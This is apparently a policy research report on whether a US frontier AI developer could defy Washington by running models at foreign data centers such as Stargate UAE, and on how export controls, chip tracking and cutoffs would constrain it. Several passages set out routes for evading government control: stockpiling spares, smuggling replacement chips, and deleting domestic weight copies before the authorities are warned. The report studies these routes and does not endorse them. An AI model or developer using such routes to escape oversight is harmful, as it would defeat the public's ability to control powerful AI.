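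A gradual expansion avoids most of these obstacles. The company buys chips with the government's permission, so it has nothing to smuggle, and it pays for foreign buildings with ordinary investments. Woodruff expects a backlash even against gradual moves, but the smallest steps have been uneventful. In April 2026, The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reported Anthropic's growth in Britain. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the company opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation. Opening an office is a much smaller step than building a data center, and President Trump's threat to tax foreign data centers shows that approval for those could end.

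Two of Woodruff's arguments still apply to a company that has expanded with permission. It will need more chips from American suppliers or from manufacturers that depend on American equipment, and it will need banks that fear American sanctions. Both constraints take time to work. A company that already had chips, power and cash abroad could run its existing models for months before the shortage affected it, and would be in serious trouble only when its rivals moved to newer hardware.

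### Blocking an exit and nationalizing

Woodruff thinks a president could keep a company in the country much more easily than nationalize it. A president can't seize private property without the consent of Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. He therefore expects export controls to keep developers in the United States some time before any nationalization.

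The act's other powers fall short of a takeover. According to Rozenshtein, the government's power to put its own orders ahead of other customers' is well established. The government may also be able to force a company to accept contracts and to decide how the company distributes its services, but presidents have barely used the power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War. An order to retrain a model without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend, because it would look like a demand for a new product.

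Blocking an exit also depends on different people than nationalization does. The government needs banks, shippers and cloud providers to refuse to help the company leave, and they have good reason to refuse. To run a nationalized developer, it needs the researchers to keep working hard. jhallard imagines a government that wins each dispute with a developer, first getting access to its model, then forcing changes to it and finally gaining seats on the board. Key researchers resign along the way, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind. A blocked exit could also hurt staff morale, but it doesn't require the staff to do anything new.

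The Cairo Review describes many steps between these two policies, including mandatory reporting, security clearances and priority access for the government. It expects Washington to prefer these steps to ownership, which would raise difficult questions about compensation and liability. President Trump has suggested something in between. In June 2026 he told reporters he favored partial government ownership, which he called a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

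The Cairo Review lists "a major offshore compute loophole" among the shocks that could push Washington toward a takeover, so an attempt to escape might cause the nationalization that the company feared. However, a ban on leaving would not stop a plotter who stayed at home.

### A company far ahead of its rivals

Woodruff writes that a company that abandoned its American assets would lose its competitive position "unless it is already extremely far ahead of all other companies". He doesn't develop this exception, but it matters a great deal here because a company that could seize power would probably have a large lead.

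No developer had such a lead in early 2026. According to jhallard, the top positions changed hands among the leading American labs within weeks or even days, and these labs were about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors. A company that could no longer train new models would lose a lead of a few weeks almost at once, but a one-year lead would last about a year if its rivals kept their pace. That could be enough time to do serious harm with the model, even if the company later lost its market share.

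However, as one of Woodruff's readers pointed out, the home government could seize the company's servers, which would give it the same model and most of the company's chips. It could then run more copies of the model than the company could. To prevent this, the company would have to delete every copy in the United States, including backups at its cloud providers, before anyone warned the authorities. Even then, the government would still have the second-best developer's model, which might or might not be good enough.

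Automation could weaken Woodruff's argument that a large departure can't stay secret. Developers are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated work. The second kind of company would have far fewer people to move. But jhallard expects governments to find such companies easier to control, because they are good at putting pressure on individual executives.

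A company that automated its research would still need chips. AI systems that do the work of hundreds of researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments, so the company would need many chips abroad before it left. With only a few thousand chips there, it could run its best model on a modest scale, but its lead would shrink while its rivals kept training.

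## How much computing power stands abroad and what it could do alone

A company that broke with its home government would have to rely on the chips it already had running abroad, because the government would stop further shipments. Governments and companies, however, usually announce the computing power they expect to have in several years, which can be many times what they have now.

### Stargate UAE

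In Abu Dhabi in May 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a five-gigawatt campus that is to include Stargate UAE. It would be the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

Khazna, G42's data center division, is building the campus's first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, for about $30 billion, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page of estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, lists G42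 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. If OpenAI defied Washington from Abu Dhabi, it would probably be using chips it didn't own.

The first phase is only 200 megawatts, split between two buildings, and by early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report that either was running. In October, Khazna told Bloomberg that the 200 megawatts would arrive before the end of the year, according to EnterpriseAM. An undated article, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, described the phase as almost finished but gave no source. Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* described Stargate UAE as still under construction in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut. On November 23, Epoch AI put the site's running capacity at zero.

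Epoch forecasts that both buildings at the site will be operating from December 1, 2026. Its latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows them partly complete. Epoch thought they were three to six months behind a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman but moving faster, and the Ajman project was more than a year late. A delay of a few months in Abu Dhabi would not be surprising.

Epoch saw no clear sign of other buildings in that image. Its median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, while Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) allows three years from October 2026. The other four gigawatts are still plans, and the Emirates may spread them over several places after Iran's attacks. At five gigawatts, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the country now does, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest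 test yet* (2026). By the same measure, the first phase would need about a hundredth, so electricity should not limit it.

The companies have said the site will use Nvidia's GB300 systems, but not how many. The usual figure of 100,000 chips comes from an estimate in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. If the 200 megawatts also have to cover cooling, which typically adds 20% to 40% to the servers' power use, the site would have roughly 73,000 to 86,000 chips.

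Epoch measures sites in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. It expects 253,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase, or about 2.5 per chip for 100,000 chips, which fits the estimate based on TrendForce's figure.

### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's goals are as large, but the credit rating agency S&P expects most of the Saudi growth to come later, near the end of the decade. Humain could have up to 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to a Khaleej Times summary of S&P's report.

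In August 2026, Humain and the developer DataVolt agreed to develop a modest 100 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, which they expect to have ready in 2028. It is part of the 360-megawatt first phase of a campus designed for 1.5 gigawatts, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*. The two companies have since signed a preliminary agreement to let Nebius, an AI cloud company, use up to half of the 100 megawatts. It is unclear how much AI capacity Humain already runs.

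A Saudi minister put the country's operating data center capacity at 467 megawatts in early 2026, or 47% of the total for the Middle East and North Africa. That figure covers all data centers, not only those with AI chips. It would mean the whole region had about one gigawatt, less than the largest American AI site alone.

| Project | Announced goal | Next stage | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 gigawatts | 200 megawatts, due by the end of 2026 | None confirmed by early December 2026 |
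| Humain | 6.0 to 6.6 gigawatts by 2034 | 100 megawatts with DataVolt in 2028 | Unclear |
| All Saudi data centers | 6.9 gigawatts by 2034 | 3 gigawatts by 2030 | 467 megawatts in early 2026, mostly not known to be for AI |

American cloud companies are also adding capacity in Saudi Arabia. EnterpriseAM reports that Microsoft planned to open a group of data centers there in November and that Amazon plans up to 50 megawatts in the kingdom's first AI zone by 2028. Developers can rent such capacity, but from companies that do most of their business in the United States.

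### The share of computing power outside the United States

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. It bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and other evidence. The five largest are all in the United States and have 4.4 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the total. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's AI company and has 1,246 megawatts, more than six times the capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

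The gap is widening quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, the same as in September. Less than a month later, Epoch had raised its estimate by 300 megawatts, more than the capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Epoch expects about 80% of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if its new estimate for Colossus 2 is too high by that factor, the site has more than four times the capacity of the Abu Dhabi phase.

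Epoch AI doesn't give a total for each country, so the share abroad has to be estimated. Its summary names two foreign sites, both in Malaysia. An earlier edition of the same list put one of them, DayOne Nusajaya, at 473 megawatts, which is 3% of the current total. If all the foreign sites on the list together had three times Nusajaya's capacity, they would make up about 9% of the tracked capacity. Some of that would serve customers other than American frontier developers.

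Epoch's list includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, which makes the foreign share look larger. But it also misses many data centers under 100 megawatts, a common size for ordinary cloud sites in Europe and Asia, which makes that share look smaller. Frontier developers can use those sites to run models for customers, although the sites are poorly suited to training a large model.

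A plausible guess is that American frontier developers have less than a tenth of their compute abroad, and almost none of the compute they would use to train a new flagship model. Google's share is the hardest to estimate because it has run its own data centers in many countries for years. Anthropic's share was probably small when it filed to go public, since it was then looking for sites around the world to make its compute less concentrated.

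The share of computing power held abroad may grow most at OpenAI. The company plans another 4.5 gigawatts in the United States with Oracle, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*. If that and the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE are both built, the Emirates will have a little under a fifth of this new capacity. The change would be small for the industry as a whole. S&P expects the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to add two to three gigawatts by 2030, less than 2% of the world's total, and expects 70% of new capacity to be in the United States and Canada.

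### Training a model with 100,000 chips

Suppose the first phase is finished, a developer has a copy of its model weights there, and it then breaks with the US government. The Emirates keep the power on and the engineers stay. No more chips or spare parts arrive, but nobody disables the existing chips remotely. These assumptions are generous because the aim is to find out what a developer could do with the machines alone.

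A training run requires a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the time it takes depends on how many operations the site can do each second. That rate is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilization is far below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

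With 100,000 chips, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each, and 35% utilization, the site does:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 8.75 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At this speed, such a run would take 66 days.

The chip speed agrees with Epoch AI's estimates for the site. Epoch expects the full gigawatt to do 4 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up eight binary digits. That is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for each H100 equivalent, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 100,000 chips in the first phase. In the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that developers have commonly used for training, a chip runs at about half that speed, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵. A developer that could do most of the work in 8-bit would finish in about 33 days.

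The other two inputs, utilization and chip count, are less certain. At 25% utilization the run would take 93 days, and at 50% it would take 46. With 73,000 chips, the low estimate that allows for cooling, it would take about 90 days at 35% utilization and about four months at 25%. In each case the site could train a model the size of the leading models of 2025 in less than half a year.

Training would occupy the whole site, however, leaving no chips to serve customers or run the company's existing models. Training on half the site would take 132 days. The final run is also only part of the computing a new model requires, because researchers first do many smaller experiments to find out what works. A company that had lost access to its American data centers would have to do these on the same chips.

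A developer might not need to train a new model from scratch. If it had its newest weights in Abu Dhabi, it could train them further there, for instance by rewarding the model for solving programming or math problems. That would improve the model with less computation than a full training run, and it would be the obvious choice for a company that wanted results within months.

Matching its rivals' next full run would be much harder. OpenAI trained its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at Abilene, Texas, according to UA.News. By the end of November 2026 that campus had 1,019,000 H100 equivalents, four times what Epoch expects in the first phase of Stargate UAE, although the campus may have been smaller during the training. A run ten times as large as the 2025 example would take the Abu Dhabi site 660 days.

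### Running copies of a finished model

An isolated site would be much better at running a model than at training one. The number of copies it could run depends mainly on memory, because a chip can work only with weights it can reach quickly. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes, plus working space for each conversation. Eight chips have about 2,300 gigabytes, which holds one copy and leaves room for conversations, so 100,000 chips could run about 12,500 copies.

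The largest models may be several times that size. One with five trillion weights would need about 24 chips per copy, so the site could run about 4,000 copies. Operators might instead spread each copy over a whole 72-chip server. The site could then run about 1,400 copies, each serving many more people.

One copy can handle many tasks at the same time. If each of the 12,500 copies worked on 50 tasks and wrote 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on each, the site would be working on 625,000 tasks at once. That workload per copy seems cautious. Even if every token used all trillion weights, at two operations per weight, each copy would need 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 5% of what its eight chips can do in 8-bit arithmetic.

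A company with hundreds of millions of users would get only a small part of the computing power it needs from the first phase of Stargate UAE, and if it relied on that site alone, it would have to turn most of its users away. But the hundreds of thousands of tasks the site could run at once might be plenty for a group that wanted AI systems for its own purposes, such as hacking or propaganda.

If the home government had seized a copy of the weights, it could run about four times as many copies of the model at Abilene alone as the company could in the first phase, and almost six times as many at Colossus 2.

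### Wear and missing parts

Chips fail, so a site without spare parts loses computing power over time. The best-known public record of such failures is from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and traced 220 of them to faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of chips would have a fault in a year.

The true rate of permanent loss is probably lower, because technicians can restart some faulty chips or take parts from broken servers to repair others. But it could be higher for a newer chip or in a desert climate. A yearly loss of 20%, more than twice Meta's rate, is a pessimistic case.

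| Share of chips that fail for good each year | Left after one year | Left after two years | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95,000 | 90,000 | 86,000 |
| 9% | 91,000 | 83,000 | 75,000 |
| 20% | 80,000 | 64,000 | 51,000 |

Even in the pessimistic case, the site would still have half its chips after three years. The number of copies it runs would fall gradually from month to month.

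Other equipment could fail more abruptly. The servers depend on pumps, power supplies and network switches, and one broken cooling system can stop a whole hall of working chips. Operators can keep spares, a precaution EnterpriseAM mentions for data centers in the Gulf because of the war. A company planning a break with its home government could fill a warehouse with them beforehand.

Repairs in the region have been slow even for companies on good terms with Washington. In September, six months after the Iranian strikes, Amazon was still replacing its damaged equipment in the Emirates. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route into the Gulf, has also delayed some construction projects.

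Smuggling could replace many of the chips that fail. At Meta's failure rate, the site would lose about 9,000 chips in the first year, which three smuggled batches of 3,000 could replace.

Faults would interrupt more work in training than in running a finished model. If 100,000 chips ran copies of a finished model on eight chips each, one chip failure would stop one copy and leave the other 12,499 running. In a large training run, the chips work in step, so one failure can interrupt all of them until the operators remove the faulty part and resume from the last saved version. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a training run on 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day at Meta's rate, or one every half hour. Developers can reduce the lost time, but these interruptions are one reason to doubt that an isolated team could keep utilization high.

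### Falling behind

The site's rivals would grow while it shrank. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 253,000 H100 equivalents planned for Abu Dhabi would have been the world's largest AI data center in the spring of 2025, but only about a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity by the end of November 2026.

If the doubling continued, the largest site would have almost nine million H100 equivalents by the middle of 2028. Construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest planned site that Epoch tracks is Microsoft's 2,263-megawatt Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch expects to be complete in the second quarter of 2028. It would have about 4.6 million H100 equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those Epoch expects at the full Stargate UAE. By mid-2028, failures at Meta's rate would have reduced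 the isolated first phase to about 220,000 H100 equivalents, about a twentieth of the largest site's computing power on the slower projection and a fortieth on the faster one.

Training runs are growing as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which predates Colossus 2's present size, projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents if trends held. The first phase would have a tenth of that. Training methods also improve each year, so the isolated company would get more out of the same computing power, but so would its rivals.

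An isolated first phase could therefore run today's best model for several years, improve it somewhat, and train a new model as large as the leading models of 2025. It could not keep up with rivals, so the company would lose any advantage the model gave it once they trained a better one.

Epoch AI expects the full one-gigawatt site to have about two million H100 equivalents, eight times as many as the first phase. It could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ run in about eight days and one ten times larger in less than three months. It would have about four fifths of the chips that Epoch projected for the largest training run, and almost half the capacity of the Wisconsin campus. A company that broke with Washington in 2028 and controlled such a site could train models close to the frontier for perhaps a year.

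Growth at the Abu Dhabi site depends on chips that have not yet arrived. Epoch notes reports of export agreements that would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At that pace and with GB300 chips, the site would need about seven more years after the first phase to reach two million H100 equivalents. Faster chips would shorten this, and G42's temporary exemption from export licenses may allow larger purchases. Epoch's date of January 2028 assumes that the chips keep coming, which American officials can still prevent.

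## Control over chips after they have left the country

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an advanced AI chip remains subject to US law after it has gone abroad, no matter who owns it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the EAR, can forbid the owner to resell the chip, move it to another country or use it for certain purposes. But BIS has no police powers in a place like Abu Dhabi, so its ability to enforce these restrictions there depends mostly on what the owner still needs from American companies.

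### How the export rules follow a chip

The EAR cover three kinds of events. An export takes a chip out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses a chip or what it is used for within one foreign country, and it can happen without anyone touching the chip.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips in Abu Dhabi. Moving them to Riyadh would be a reexport, and selling them to an Emirati company without moving them would be an in-country transfer. Either may require a license from the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But a company that defied its government would most want to keep the chips and go on running the same models on them. That is neither a reexport nor an in-country transfer, even if the company is ignoring an order from Washington about something else.

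Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them, and many never pass through the United States. BIS covers them through its foreign direct product rule, which makes a product made abroad subject to the EAR if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant that depends on them. For advanced AI chips the rule applies whatever the destination, and a chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to a summary in The National Law Review (2026). So a company that Washington had cut off could not legally get around the ban by ordering servers from a Taiwanese firm.

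BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as limits on who may use the chips or a duty to report on them. If the holder breaks a condition, BIS can impose a fine or refuse the next license. The EAR also forbid anyone to repair, finance or otherwise service an item they know was exported or transferred illegally. An American engineer who replaced a part in a diverted server could therefore be breaking the law.

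BIS can cut off a particular company by adding it to the Entity List, which is public. Suppliers need a license to send American goods, software or technology to the foreign companies and people on the list, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. It could add a developer's Emirati subsidiary. BIS can also send a supplier an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that supplier immediately, without public rulemaking. It used such a letter in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China.

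BIS can issue ordinary rules almost as fast. In July 2026 it changed the export rules for the United Arab Emirates, and the change took effect the day the text became public, four days before formal publication. Congress has exempted export rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

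A cutoff would cover software and technical help as well as hardware. In December 2024, BIS issued another Federal Register rule clarifying its controls on the keys that unlock items such as software tools. If a supplier is barred from sending a new key, the customer's software lapses. This would probably do limited harm to a data center, because much of the software for running AI models is open source, and an operator that already has a copy would lose only the updates.

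### The licenses for G42 and Humain

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE, and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Based on TrendForce's estimate of the servers' power use, 35,000 chips would draw about 68 megawatts, a third of the power planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

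Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement didn't spell out. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, Bloomberg, 2025) reported that BIS was "engaging" with G42 and Humain about the requirements and would monitor compliance. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggested making the requirements public.

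BIS does publish conditions in some cases. Under a January 2026 rule on chips for China, also in the Federal Register, a seller may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.

The Gulf conditions may be similar, in which case they would guard against resale and theft but not against an American developer that defied Washington. A promise by G42 or Humain to switch off the chips at BIS's request would matter much more, but outsiders can't tell whether either company made one.

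G42 needs no license for new chips while its exemption under the July 2026 rule lasts, so no license conditions apply to those chips. The rule itself contains no security requirements for them. G42 may have privately agreed to some, and the conditions of its November 2025 approval presumably still apply to any chips it bought under that approval.

### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. On November 19, 2026, BIS put a rule into effect to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through "data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it.

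Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, most importantly China. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), summed over all the chips those customers can use.

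A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 750 of them reach the limit. A GB300 chip does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 60,000, and 200 of them, which fill fewer than three racks, reach the limit. With 100,000 of these chips, the first phase of Stargate UAE would have a total TPP about 500 times the limit.

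An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer over several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centers together. If an operator won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If a data center bought 5,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs permission from BIS because the use of the chips would change. This holds even if the current owner had no part in the original sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

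Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The Legal 500 finds it unclear what happens to an operator whose application is still pending when the 90 days end. The penalty concerns future supplies. BIS can't turn off the machines of an operator in Malaysia, even if it tells the operator that it is breaking American law.

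BIS regulates the chips in a data center but not the renting of them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the parties, the type and number of chips, and where they went. These reports will help the US government track what American companies are building in these countries and notice a gradual build-up. The July rule for the Emirates does not require a comparable monthly report.

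BIS used the same rule to formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy none, and most others, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, had caps. Companies from the top tier could build above the caps if they kept 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

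That directly limited the share of a developer's chips that could end up beyond the reach of the United States and its allies, but the limit was loose. A developer with a million chips could have kept 250,000 in the Gulf, more than twice the number planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE. The rule would have done more to protect Washington's control over the development of new models than to stop developers from running finished ones out of its reach.

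### What now applies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The November rule left in place the special treatment the Emirates received in July. Advanced chips still need a license there unless the recipient is on a list approved by BIS. Saudi Arabia has no such list, and the exemption for American companies covers only the five newly added countries. Microsoft therefore needs a license for chips in Riyadh but not in Abu Dhabi.

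| Recipient of advanced chips | License required? |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies | No |
| G42 and its cloud division Core42 | Not until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries, in the Emirates | No |
| Other companies in the Emirates | Yes, but BIS presumes approval |
| Any company in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
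| A data center in any country that gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP | Yes, and BIS decides case by case |

Anthropic is not on the list, and BIS gave no reason in the rule. Anthropic can apply, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund, isn't listed either, but BIS wrote that it intends to look favorably on license applications involving the fund.

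Approved companies still have to obey the rules on forbidden uses and users, including the new one on Chinese customers. If G42's approval lapses in April, future deliveries will need a license again. The rule doesn't require G42 to return the chips it has already received.

### Headquarters as a stand-in for trust

These rules sort companies mostly by where they have their headquarters. BIS has taken this approach for some time, requiring licenses for chips going to Chinese companies wherever their data centers are, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains. The approach makes sense because a government can usually give orders to the managers at headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may have to obey Beijing, and an American company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi will normally obey Washington. A supplier can also check a customer's headquarters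 much more easily than its intentions.

The test works badly for an American company that defies its own government. Suppose OpenAI had its best model running at Stargate UAE and its leaders ignored an American order. OpenAI would still be on the list of approved recipients and would have no Chinese customers to report. A supplier that followed the November rule carefully would find nothing wrong and would keep shipping chips. BIS could remove OpenAI from the list within a day, but someone in Washington would first have to notice the defiance and decide to act.

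The rules would restrict a defiant American company in some cases. If it ran short of money and rented its chips to Chinese firms, it would need a license above the 12,000,000 limit. If it replaced its American chips with Chinese ones, it could face penalties. Jenner & Block reports that BIS warned in May 2025 guidance against buying or using certain advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world.

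A company that openly moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi would have worse access to chips than one that stayed in California. It would lose its exemption in the five newly added countries, which depends on having American headquarters. In the Emirates, BIS approved companies like OpenAI by name as American companies, so it would presumably withdraw approval from one that had left. The company would then need a license for each new purchase, and BIS could easily drop its presumption of approval. As far as chips are concerned, a company that wants freedom from Washington does better to keep its headquarters in the United States and build data centers abroad. This is one more reason to expect companies to keep their operations split between countries rather than leave entirely.

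To keep its privileges after April 2027 without applying again, G42 has to become an American company. This would give US courts and regulators more power over it. But Sheikh Tahnoun, the Emirati president's brother, might still control G42, and its data centers would still be in the Emirates, so the change alone wouldn't settle which government it would obey in a crisis.

### Megaspeed and the search for missing chips

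Export rules are of little use if BIS doesn't know where the chips are. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, is the best-known example. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted AI chips to China. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

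The Commerce Department waited another 17 months before it put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. About two weeks earlier, a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had drawn wide attention to the case. Lawmakers from both parties have questioned the delay, and the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to dpa-AFX's *Megaspeed will mit US-Behörden kooperieren* (2026). The Justice and Commerce departments have so far spoken only of criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

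The listing took legal effect the day it became public, and almost all of the delay came before that, while officials investigated and decided what to do. Officials would presumably respond faster to a developer that openly defied the president, since they would not have to prove anything. A developer quietly preparing to do so would look more like Megaspeed, a customer that officials suspected but that had a plausible business.

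In late November, Bloomberg found some of the missing hardware in China. A company had offered a rack of 72 GB300 chips at a Shanghai data center as collateral for a loan, and the filings included the rack's serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that a Taiwanese firm had built the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Nvidia's chief executive had once claimed that these systems, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. It is unclear how the rack got to Shanghai.

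Congress may soon require better chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, written assurances or location signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called such on-chip mechanisms "potentially infeasible" (SIA 2026). But Nvidia's representatives privately said they could do such tracking, according to Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

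By early December, the bill wasn't yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The agreement also includes two other bills on chips and China. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the White House has added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

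A location signal could work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only this chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away. That is precise enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shanghai, but probably not one Emirati data center from another. If an operator disconnected the chip from the internet, the missing reply would be the only warning.

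Location checks are a good way to counter smuggling, but they would add little against a defiant developer, because everyone would already know that its chips were in Abu Dhabi, as the paperwork stated. None of the bill's three methods, as Newsroom America describes them, switches a chip off. The checks would help mainly by making it harder to resupply the site, since a smuggled replacement chip would have to either not report its location or reveal it.

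Smugglers could probably still replace the chips that fail. The Straits Times reports that US officials think the illegal chip trade with China alone is worth billions of dollars.

### How quickly a cutoff would work

BIS could cut off a company within a day of deciding to. The effects would arrive at different times.

| What Washington stops | When the site would notice | What the site would lose |
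|---|---|---|
| New chips | At the next planned delivery | Growth |
| Spare parts | When its own stock runs out, perhaps after months | A few percent of its chips a year, or a whole hall if a cooling part is missing |
| Repairs and technical help from American firms | At the next serious fault | Quick recovery from breakdowns |
| Software updates and keys | When a key expires or an unpatched security flaw appears | Some programs, and protection against hackers |

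None of these measures would immediately stop a finished model from running, so a cutoff would do little against a quick seizure of power. It would work much better against a company trying to avoid a safety rule for years.

A company could weaken the cutoff by storing spare parts, downloading its software and taking delivery of as many chips as possible beforehand. The license-free period in the Emirates makes it easier to stockpile chips for now. But G42's exemption ends in April 2027 unless BIS or G42 acts, so Washington can reduce the flow of chips by waiting.

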